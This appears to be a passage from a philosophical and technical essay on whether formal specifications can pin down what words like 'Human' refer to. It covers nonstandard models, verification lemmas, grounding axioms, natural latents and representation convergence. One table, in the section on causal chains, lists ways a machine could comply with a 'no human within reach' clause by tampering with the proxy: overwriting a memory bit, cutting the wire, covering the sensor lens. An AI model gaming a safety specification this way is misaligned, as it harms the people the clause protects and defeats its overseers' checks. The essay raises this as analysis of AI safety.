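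Second-order axioms let a machine prove more. Second-order Peano arithmetic with the comprehension axioms (PA₂) proves Con(PA), so if someone adds ¬Con(PA), the machine can derive a contradiction and reject the result. But the same problem arises for PA₂ itself if someone adds the sentence that PA₂ is inconsistent. Although no full model satisfies the combined theory, the rules derive no contradiction from it if PA₂ is consistent. A machine that reasons from the combined theory will then prove that a search for a contradiction in PA₂ halts, even though the search never halts.

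The additional strength can also matter for ordinary-looking loops. One such loop starts with a number written as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents written the same way. The first step replaces every 2 with a 3, subtracts 1, and rewrites the result in powers of 3. The next step replaces every 3 with a 4 and subtracts 1 again, and so on. Starting from 3, this gives 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. Starting from 4, it gives 4, 26, 41, 60, 83 and keeps growing for an enormous number of steps. Reuben Goodstein proved that every such sequence eventually reaches 0. PA can prove this for each starting number separately, but not for all of them at once. Second-order arithmetic can, as *Standard and Nonstandard Numbers* notes, so a machine using it can verify that a program that computes these sequences always halts.

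First-order set theory proves the same result and many others. The second-order proofs can also be written in a first-order theory with two kinds of object, numbers and sets of numbers, and with comprehension as a list of axioms. A machine using that theory would find the same theorems. So for a designer, the strength of the axioms about sets matters much more than the logic they are written in.

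### Yudkowsky's dialogues and Landsburg's criticism

In a series of dialogues for readers without a background in logic, Yudkowsky asked what second-order logic could do for an AI. In *Logical Pinpointing* (2012), a speaker tries to explain numbers to a logician who has never heard of them. Whenever he gives an axiom, the logician finds a structure that satisfies it but isn't the numbers, such as one containing two numbers that are each other's successors. The second-order induction axiom then excludes every remaining unwanted structure. The logician concludes that the axioms determine what the word "number" is about, rather than being assumptions about numbers we could already talk about.

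*Standard and Nonstandard Numbers* illustrates what induction rules out with someone who answers "yes" or "no" for each number. They say "yes" to 0, and whenever they say "yes" to a number, they say "yes" to the next. First-order induction implies that they can't say "no" to any number if their answers follow a rule expressible in the language. Second-order induction implies that they can't say "no" to any number even if they answer at random. The example makes the difference easy to grasp, but it relies on "all subsets" as much as the second-order axiom does, because it has to cover every possible pattern of answers, and each pattern amounts to a set of numbers.

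In a later dialogue by Yudkowsky, one speaker expects never to see the contradiction search for PA halt, and points out that first-order PA doesn't justify this prediction. The other replies that first-order set theory does, because it proves that PA is consistent. The first then asks about a search for contradictions in set theory. Predicting that this search never halts would require a still stronger theory, then another for that theory, and so on. The first speaker suspects that anyone who keeps making these predictions is really assuming that only ordinary steps ever occur.

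That seems a fair description of how people reason. It could affect a machine too, since a machine that accepts a theory could go on to accept that the theory is consistent. But any fixed rule for doing this produces axioms that a computer could list, so Gödel's theorem applies to them too. The opponent asks how to make an AI reason as though only ordinary steps existed, and the first speaker admits that he is still working on it. The opponent expects any formal version to look just like reasoning in first-order set theory, and is right at least about deduction.

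The first speaker's argument about learning is stronger. A machine that has seen induction work for many properties could adopt one second-order axiom that explains all these cases. A first-order learner would have to adopt infinitely many axioms with no apparent connection between them. The opponent answers that one could design a learner to give some probability to an infinite list of axioms that a computer can generate. Either design might work, but neither would determine which numbers the learner's sentences are about.

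Readers' comments focused on "all subsets". One reader raised the familiar objection that theorems about second-order models depend on set theory. Another thought the real question was whether anyone could give an AI the idea of all subsets, since no rules of proof capture it. That reader wondered whether some kind of mathematical intuition could capture it instead.

The economist Steven Landsburg had already criticised *Logical Pinpointing* in *Accounting for Numbers* (2012). He agreed that the second-order axioms have a unique model but wrote that "second order logic is not logic". He argued that logic is a mechanical way of drawing conclusions from the form of sentences. Finding all the second-order consequences of the axioms requires understanding what the sentences mean, so Yudkowsky can't use those consequences to explain how the sentences get their meaning.

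Landsburg also claimed that no computer can check second-order proofs. This is wrong for proofs that use the standard rules, which a computer can check easily. The claim does hold for any system of rules that captures every consequence under full semantics, since no such system is mechanical, and that is all his argument needs.

Landsburg's other criticism was that the uniqueness theorem needs a substantial amount of set theory, so Yudkowsky has explained numbers by taking sets for granted. Landsburg also thought that Yudkowsky's logician could not understand proofs without understanding numbers, because a proof is a sequence of steps and anyone who understands sequences already knows a lot about numbers. His own view is that numbers are "out there" and that people can intuit them directly. A reader, Keshav Srinivasan, asked whether this intuition reveals any facts about numbers that reasoning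 without it could not. The question also matters for machines, because a designer would need to know how to build the intuition if it does reveal such facts, but could otherwise leave it out without reducing the theorems the machine can prove.

### Lemmas that remove nonstandard counterexamples

Engineers who verify software lose proofs to nonstandard models that are much less exotic than the one in which PA is inconsistent. Murali and colleagues work through an example from Liquid Haskell, one of the tools that unfold definitions. The program defines addition by two rules:

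$$0 + m = m, \qquad S(n) + m = S(n + m)$$

The engineer wants to prove that n + m = m + n. Unfolding the definitions can't prove it, because they have a model in which it is false. Besides the ordinary numbers, this model contains a series …, −2′, −1′, 0′, 1′, 2′, … that has no first member, and in it

$$i' + 0 = (i+1)'$$

So 0′ + 0 is 1′, while 0 + 0′ is 0′ by the first rule. The second rule ties each sum in the series to the one before it, but the series has no beginning, so all the sums can be wrong by the same amount.

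To remove this model, the engineer adds the lemma that n + 0 = n and proves it by induction. The lemma holds for 0, and if it holds for n, the second rule makes it hold for S(n). The tool can check each step by unfolding, but the engineer has to set up the induction.

Even with this lemma, a straightforward induction for n + m = m + n still fails, because in another model (−1)′ + 0′ is 0′ but 0′ + (−1)′ is −2′. The engineer rules out that model with a second lemma, n + S(m) = S(n + m), and the proof then succeeds. The same problem occurs with data structures. In a search tree with no bottom, a program meant to store a value can descend forever without storing it, so a later search finds nothing.

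Adding a clause that says every list has a whole-number length does not exclude all such cases. Murali and colleagues explain that the theory of whole numbers has nonstandard models of its own, in which an endless list can have a nonstandard length.

*Synthesizing Inductive Lemmas for Reasoning with First-Order Logic with Least Fixpoints* (Murali, Pena and colleagues, 2020), by some of the same researchers, describes a program that suggests lemmas automatically, using counterexample models to guide the search. When a proof fails, the program extracts a finite model that shows why, and looks for a lemma that would exclude it. The deviant model is useful because it shows which clause is missing. If a small genuine data structure refutes the proposed lemma, later proposals have to be true of that structure. If the lemma might be true but the program can't prove its induction step, another model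 shows what went wrong, and later proposals have to avoid the same failure. The user chooses the form that lemmas may take, and if some set of lemmas of that form would complete the proof, the program eventually finds such a set.

A more recent project deliberately keeps some deviant readings. Consider the definition "x is a list if x is empty or the rest of x is a list". If a chain of memory cells loops back on itself, the definition is satisfied whether or not we count the chain as a list. Programmers mean the smallest collection that satisfies the definition, which excludes the loop. No complete proof method exists for definitions read this way. Murali, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2026), in *FO-Complete Program Verification for Heap Logics*, therefore allow every collection that satisfies the definition. They developed two logics for programs that modify linked data, with a procedure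 that eventually proves every claim true on all these readings. Anything it proves is also true on the programmer's reading. It misses claims true only on that reading, and the engineer again has to supply lemmas for those.

These lemmas are less demanding than second-order logic because each needs induction for only a single property. But they can't rule out every nonstandard model. Some nonstandard models satisfy all of first-order Peano arithmetic, and therefore every lemma it can prove. Con(PA) and Goodstein's theorem are each false in some of these models, so first-order Peano arithmetic can't prove them.

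### Deadlines and fixed sizes

If the writer can set a limit in advance, they can avoid much of this difficulty. Suppose that the halting clause requires a halt within 1,000 steps. Q proves that

$$x \le 1000 \;\rightarrow\; (x = 0 \vee x = 1 \vee \ldots \vee x = 1000)$$

so no model of Q has an extra step before step 1,000. For a given program and input, "It halts within 1,000 steps" is therefore true in every model of Q or false in every model of Q. "It eventually halts" has no such guarantee, because a program that never halts may halt at a late step in some of the models. The deadline also turns a liveness property into a safety property, since a test can refute the clause by running the machine for 1,000 steps without a halt.

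The clause has to state the actual number of steps. If it only requires a halt "within N steps" and the specification doesn't define N, N can be a late number, just as the length of a list can.

A finite domain gives the writer even more control. Any finite structure with finitely many symbols has a first-order sentence that describes it completely, up to isomorphism. For a structure with n objects, the sentence has the form

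$$\exists x_1 \ldots \exists x_n\,\big(\mathrm{Diff}(x_1,\ldots,x_n) \wedge \forall y\,(y = x_1 \vee \ldots \vee y = x_n) \wedge D(x_1,\ldots,x_n)\big)$$

Diff states that the objects are all different. D lists, for every symbol, which objects it applies to and which it doesn't. Any model of the sentence has exactly n objects arranged in the same pattern, though "human" can still stand for the crates. The sentence can get very long, because a relation between pairs of objects needs n² entries, so one relation on 1,000 objects needs a million. To permit several different runs, a writer can leave some entries out, and every model will still have n objects.

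The sentence has to state the size, because the machine has no complete method of proof if the sentence only requires the domain to be finite. Murali and colleagues cite a theorem of Boris Trakhtenbrot, which implies that no machine can list all the first-order sentences that are true in all finite structures, and no others. If a program halts, its history up to that point is a finite structure. So for each program there is a sentence that is true in all finite structures exactly when the program never halts. A machine that could list the sentences true in all finite structures would therefore identify every program that never halts. The programs that do halt can be identified by running them, so the two methods together would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved unsolvable.

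Limiting the size of a program's input helps in the same way as a deadline. Suppose we want to prove that a program can't crash with a memory error on any input of up to 1,000 bytes. There are only finitely many such inputs. If the program finishes on each of them, the claim is about finitely many finite runs, so it has the same truth value in every model of Q. Larger inputs would need a separate proof, and a single proof for inputs of every size would usually need induction again.

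## Whether grounding axioms can tie a specification to people and things

A deadline rules out the late halts, but nothing similar stops "Human" in the clause "no human is harmed" from referring to crates. Even a complete description of the six people and crates allows that reading. An obvious remedy is to add axioms that explain what "Human" stands for, perhaps by mentioning the equipment that detects people.

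When Putnam wrote *Models and Reality*, many cognitive psychologists pictured the brain as a computer with an inner language, "mentalese". One proposal was that the brain understands this language simply by having a program for using it. In the paper, Putnam objected that such a program "refers only to what is inside the computer". The machine follows its rules by checking places in memory, such as where a sensor stores its result. As long as the stored result is the same, the machine does the same thing whatever is in front of the sensor. If the program is all there is to understanding the language, it is hard to see how a predicate could stand for a set of things outside the computer.

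### Three axioms about a sensor

A grounding axiom ties the words of a specification to sensors, causes or things in the world. Suppose the warehouse has a gate with a heat sensor, s. In both the run the writer pictured and the actual run, Ann walks through the gate and the sensor fires once. The machine stops for her in the pictured run but hits her in the actual one. The harm clause is true of the actual run if "Human" stands for the three crates, so the writer wants to exclude that reading.

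The first attempt is a definition:

$$\forall x\,(\mathrm{Human}(x) \leftrightarrow (\mathrm{Living}(x) \wedge \mathrm{Talks}(x)))$$

This is true on the crate reading if "Living" and "Talks" also apply to the crates. A longer definition that mentioned bones and DNA would only add more words to reinterpret.

The second attempt states what the sensor detects:

$$\forall x\,(\mathrm{Detects}(s,x) \rightarrow \mathrm{Human}(x))$$

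Here "s" can go on naming the real sensor. "Detects" simply relates the sensor to crate 1 instead of Ann.

The third attempt is about causes. Whenever the sensor fires, a human caused it:

$$\forall e\,(\mathrm{Firing}(e) \rightarrow \exists x\,(\mathrm{Human}(x) \wedge \mathrm{Causes}(x,e)))$$

"Firing" can keep its meaning too, as long as "Causes" relates crate 1 to the firing.

| Word | Ordinary reading of the actual run | Crate reading of the actual run |
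|---|---|---|
| Human, Living, Talks | Ann, Ben, Cem | crates 1, 2, 3 |
| Detects | s detects Ann | s "detects" crate 1 |
| Causes | Ann causes the firing | crate 1 "causes" the firing |
| Harmed | Ann | Ann |
| The three axioms | true | true |
| The harm clause | false | true |

The Push-Through Construction guarantees the same result for any further axiom.

The axioms are still useful to someone whose other words already have meanings. If "Causes" stood for causation and "Firing" for the firing of the real sensor, the third axiom would exclude the crate reading, because no crate made the sensor fire. A grounding axiom can use words that already refer to fix the reference of others, as Lewis's detective did with "Jack the Ripper". But the first words to refer have to get their reference from something else.

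### The axiom and the wire

Suppose the writer adds the axiom "This sensor is connected to that lock", meaning the lock on the gate. If nobody installs the wire, the machine proves that the gate will lock when Ann approaches, but the gate stays open. If an electrician installs the wire and nobody adds the axiom, the gate locks, although the machine can't prove that it will. Reinterpreting the axiom so that it is about a lamp and a crate doesn't change the current in the wire.

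Putnam could accept all of this as science, but he thought it was futile to hope that the world would determine what our words stand for, since "the world does not pick models or interpret languages". On his view, the wire is a fact about the machine and does not help settle how to interpret its symbols. Devitt, like Lewis, distinguishes conforming to a constraint from stating it, so he would say that the wire can help fix what a symbol refers to even if the specification never mentions the wire. Van Fraassen would treat the wire as evidence for people trying to find out what the machine's symbols mean.

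Neither defenders of full semantics nor internalists address the wire. Their theorems compare structures, so they cannot rule out the crate reading, which has the right structure. Field's appeal to physical time is more like an appeal to the wire, because he relied on time itself rather than a description of it.

We can know whether the gate will lock without settling this dispute, but the dispute matters when the specification contains the word "Human" and someone asks which runs satisfy it. Lewis and Devitt seem right that a real connection between the word and people could help answer that question, and that an axiom about the connection can't replace it.

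### Which link in the chain

The wire connects the lock to other things besides Ann. Her body gives off infrared radiation, which warms the detector. This changes a voltage, which sets a bit in the machine's memory. Each of these helps cause what the machine does next, and "Human" could stand for any of them. Suppose the specification requires that the arm never moves while a human is within reach, and the machine searches for the easiest way to comply.

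| What "a human is within reach" stands for | How the machine could comply and still hit Ann |
|---|---|
| The bit is set | Overwrite the bit |
| The voltage is high | Cut the wire |
| Radiation is reaching the sensor | Cover the lens |
| A warm body is within reach | Give Ann a suit that keeps her surface cold |
| A person is within reach | It couldn't |

When everything works normally, all five conditions hold together, so a record of normal operation fits all five readings.

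Putnam noticed a similar problem for Gareth Evans's theory that a word refers to the dominant source of the beliefs people express with it. The dominant source of our beliefs about electrons may well be textbooks, in which case "electron" might refer to textbooks. Evans dealt with such cases by requiring the right type of causal chain. The warehouse needs the same kind of constraint, but someone has to say which type is right. Lewis's naturalness doesn't help by itself, because infrared radiation has a much shorter physical definition than a human being.

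Coelho Mollo and Millière offer a more promising constraint, which Rhee (2026) discusses while reviewing the debate about language models in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*. For an internal state to refer to something, they require that it stand in a suitable causal and informational relation to that thing, and that a history of selection have given it the function of carrying that information. If engineers kept this sensor because it fired when people came near, then its function is to indicate people. If its lens is covered, it fails at that function but still refers to people. This is an advantage, because any account of reference has to allow for mistakes.

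But selection can only distinguish between two things if one sometimes occurred without the other during selection. If every warm body in the engineers' tests was a person, they had as much reason to keep a detector of warm bodies as a detector of people. They could separate the two by testing the sensor with heated mannequins and with workers in cold suits. To separate a person from the bit in memory, they need a test whose scores don't come from the machine's own memory. If they score the machine by watching video, they select for whatever looks safe on video.

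### The pointers problem and natural latents

AI safety researchers call a version of this the pointers problem. People mostly care about things they infer, such as whether Ann is safe, rather than the light that reaches their eyes. They want her to be safe, which is different from wanting to believe that she is. "Ann is safe" is a variable in a person's model of the world, and a machine may model the world quite differently. The machine then has to identify which of its own variables corresponds to this one. There may be none, because people can care about things that don't exist.

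John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis offers some hope. It holds that many kinds of mind will learn roughly the same concepts, because the world itself makes those concepts useful. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, proved a theorem about when one agent's concepts must be translatable into another's. Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to two observations, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different hidden variables. Each hidden variable has to account for the whole connection between the observations, so that once Bob knows the value of his, X₁ gives him no further information about X₂. Alice's variable Λ is a *natural latent* if it meets this condition and if she can also work out its value from either observation alone:

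$$\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$$

The theorem is that Alice can guarantee her variable is a function of Bob's, whichever variable he uses, if and only if hers is a natural latent.

In one direction, anything Alice can work out from either observation alone is information the two observations share, and Bob's variable must contain all shared information. In the other direction, Bob can use either X₁ or X₂ itself as his hidden variable, so Alice's variable has to be a function of each.

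The temperature of a gas is an example. We can measure it from any sizeable portion of the gas, and once we know it, the details of one portion give us almost no information about those of a distant one. The theorem also has an approximate version. Wentworth and Lorell consider a coin of unknown bias flipped 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times. From either batch, we can nearly always infer whether heads or tails was more common in the other, and they calculate that the bias determines this result to within about 0.12 bits.

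In the warehouse, X₁ could be a camera image and X₂ the reading of a scale in the floor. A variable that records only whether someone is standing there isn't a natural latent, because larger people both look larger and weigh more, so the image and the reading are still correlated once we know someone is there. A variable that also includes the person's size might come close to being one.

In the exact case, this doesn't give us a way to choose Ann over the radiation, even though the radiation affects the camera but not the scale. A natural latent equals f₁(X₁), which one can calculate from the image alone. "A person of this size is on the scale" and "The image shows a person of this size" therefore always have the same value, and the theorem treats them as the same variable. Their values can differ only if something goes wrong with the camera, and the exact theorem doesn't apply where that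 can happen.

Natural latents also match only up to isomorphism. A variable that is 0 when someone is there and 1 when nobody is would work as well as one with the values swapped. Natural latents don't always exist, and the two agents have to agree on what they observe and how to divide it into parts. Wentworth and Lorell add that agents who want to communicate still have to find out which words stand for which latents. The theorem can guarantee that a machine's model contains the information its operators care about, but it doesn't connect the symbol "Human" to that information. *The Plan*, a 2025 progress report on this research, proposes testing the mathematics on many ordinary physical systems.

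### What language models and vision models share

Experiments can show whether different systems learn the same concepts. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that as neural networks grow, those trained on text and those trained on images come to represent the world in the same way. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) proves a version of it. If text and images depict one world, and the training examples relate the same states of that world, then the two training problems are the same problem in different coordinates, and their solutions coincide up to a rotation. As with Dedekind's theorem, this is agreement about structure, and someone who wants to match the two systems still has to find the rotation.

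Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, looked for such rotations across 45 models. For each word, they calculated the change to a model's internal state that most increases its tendency to output that word. They then used 1,446 words to fit a single rotation from one model's changes to another's, and tested it on words they had left out. In one test, they gave a vision model a picture with a dog on each side. They took a language model's change from "dog" to "elephant", rotated it, and added it to the vision model's representation of the left half. The vision model then identified an elephant on the left and a dog on the right. Across such tests, the vision model identified the new object in the chosen half alone 92% of the time, although three of the four language models had learned only from text. When they fitted the rotation to wrongly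 paired words, the success rate was 0%.

That vision model had been trained on images with text, which might explain the match. Murphy and Brostow therefore repeated the experiment with 19 image classifiers that had learned only to sort photographs into 1,000 numbered categories. The rotation worked in both directions for every pair of models, but its effect was only 20–23% as large as the effect of the receiving model's own vectors. About two-thirds of the rotation's effect also applied to closely related categories.

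A theorem by Sutter and colleagues, discussed in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), gives reason to be suspicious of any claim to have found a concept inside a network. It implies that with flexible enough mappings, one can describe a network as carrying out any suitable algorithm. This is much like Newman's objection that one can always find some relation with the right structure. Murphy and Brostow's result isn't trivial in this way, because a rotation is a very restricted kind of mapping and their rotation worked for words they hadn't used to fit it.

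They did have to tell the fitting procedure which words to pair. Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match!*, tried to do without such pairings, using only the distances between items within each model, and matched images with words in many of their test problems. If this worked in general, it would be a serious obstacle to relabelling. The text model's "human" would match the vision model's people, and crates would fit badly because they have the wrong neighbours. A sceptic could reinterpret the word "distance", but that wouldn't change the distances in the vision model.

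Blind matching probably doesn't work in general. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, point out that it has succeeded only in restricted settings. They also repeated the kind of measurement that had supported the original hypothesis. For each picture and its caption, they found the ten most similar pictures according to a vision model and the ten most similar captions according to a language model, then counted how many belonged together. The overlap was 0.135 with 1,024 picture-caption pairs to search, but only 0.008 with 15 million. The two kinds of model agreed well about broad categories but much less about the differences within them. For a photograph of a car, the vision model's closest matches might be cars in the same pose, while the language model's might be captions about the same make.

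Some of the similarity may not come from the world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) attributes much of it to shared architecture and reports that, by a standard measure, language models with random weights were more alike (0.864) than trained ones (0.612). Architecture alone can't explain Murphy and Brostow's result, because the rotation failed completely when they paired the words wrongly.

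So trained models probably do separate people from crates in similar ways, which is encouraging for the harm clause. The evidence that they agree on the finer distinction between a person and a mannequin is weaker. These experiments also leave the choice between links open, because the vision model's concept of an elephant could be about elephants or about images of them. When the researchers changed the model's internal state, it reported an elephant although there was neither an elephant nor a picture of one.

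*An Ontology of Representations* criticises these hypotheses, arguing that models are converging on the human-scale world as people's instruments and theories present it, rather than on objective kinds. This is a good objection to the claim that every advanced mind will share our concepts. It is less worrying for the writer of the harm clause, who only needs the machine to have the human concept of a human.

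### Meaning inherited from text

A language model might also mean humans by "human" because the people who wrote its training text did. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as one of three replies to sceptics about meaning in such models. Most of us can refer to the Andromeda galaxy only because our community already has a name for it, and Mandelkern and Linzen argue that language models may inherit reference in the same way. This deals with Putnam's textbook example, because the causal chain goes through the textbook to the physicists who named the electron.

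Piantadosi and Hill defend another of the three replies, that a concept's meaning lies largely in its relations to other concepts. This can't help with the crates, since relabelling preserves all those relations. Pavlick's reply, the third, is to answer the question by studying the models' representations.

*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) is more skeptical of inherited reference. It argues that language models avoid the problem of connecting symbols with things rather than solve it. On this view, they depend on connections people have already made, which they can only weaken, by making things up. Someone who accepts inherited reference could agree with most of this, because they think connections made by people are enough for a model's words to refer.

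The warehouse specification benefits from inherited reference only if the machine treats "Human" as the English word. A proof-search program would behave the same way if the writer replaced "Human" with "P17" throughout. Rhee objects that even for a language model, a history of use doesn't explain how inherited reference guides what the model does. Many people use "elm" to mean elms but can't tell an elm from a beech. Similarly, a machine could mean humans by "human" and still fail to recognise Ann in a cold suit. Inherited reference would make the harm clause false if the machine hit her, but it wouldn't prevent the collision.

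### Whether a specification of harm must be incomplete

Several recent papers argue that no formal specification of harm or human values can be adequate. Their arguments are mostly about something other than relabelling. Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, treats real harm as a random variable O and the content of the specification as another, I. The main theorem is that the specification always has less information about harm than there is to have:

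$$I(O;I) < H(O)$$

H(O) measures the uncertainty about what is harmful, and I(O;I) measures how much of that uncertainty the specification removes. Standard information theory implies only that I(O;I) is no greater than H(O). To get a strict inequality, Young assumes that harm is external to the specification and therefore contains information the specification lacks. This last step is what the proof needs to show, and it does not follow from harm being external. An accurate record of a coin toss is separate from the coin, yet it contains all the information about how the coin landed.

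Young may still be right that any real specification of harm will be incomplete. People disagree about whether "harm" covers distress or financial loss, and doctors disagree about whether to treat one severe injury or five moderate ones. These disagreements are about which ordinary meaning to choose and what follows from it, and the crate reading would remain even if everyone agreed on both.

In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) gives three reasons for a similar conclusion. Facts about what people choose don't imply what they ought to choose, people's values conflict in ways that no single ranking can capture, and AI systems change the world for which people wrote the specification. The first two reasons concern what the specification should require, while the third is partly about interpretation. "Transparency" once seemed to mean giving clear explanations of one's reasoning, but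 a machine can give clear explanations that don't match how it reached its answer. As with the person and the bit in memory, earlier uses of the word fitted both readings, because people had applied it to explanations that were both clear and accurate.

Engineers can sometimes leave a difficult word out of a specification. If they prove that a program and its compiler are correct together, the final theorem can be about what the hardware does, and nobody who relies on it has to check a definition of the programming language. If they left out "human" in the same way, and let the machine work out its own model of people as a means to some simpler goal, someone would still have to check that the goal guarantees people's safety, and for that they would need to know what counts as a person. The remaining words would also need to refer to the right things.

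Young's other 2025 paper, *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, makes a suggestion that depends less on words. It proposes hardware that limits a machine's speed, force and reach whatever its software does, much as a circuit breaker responds only to current. It also proves that a simplified version of checking whether ambiguous terms have a consistent interpretation is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case. This difficulty is irrelevant to relabelling, because the crate reading is consistent. The physical limits are more useful. A spring that gives way under a certain force makes the arm gentler with both Ann and the crates, whatever "Human" stands for. People still have to choose the force by finding out what a human body can withstand, and the spring doesn't prevent harms that need little force, such as locking Ann in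 overnight.
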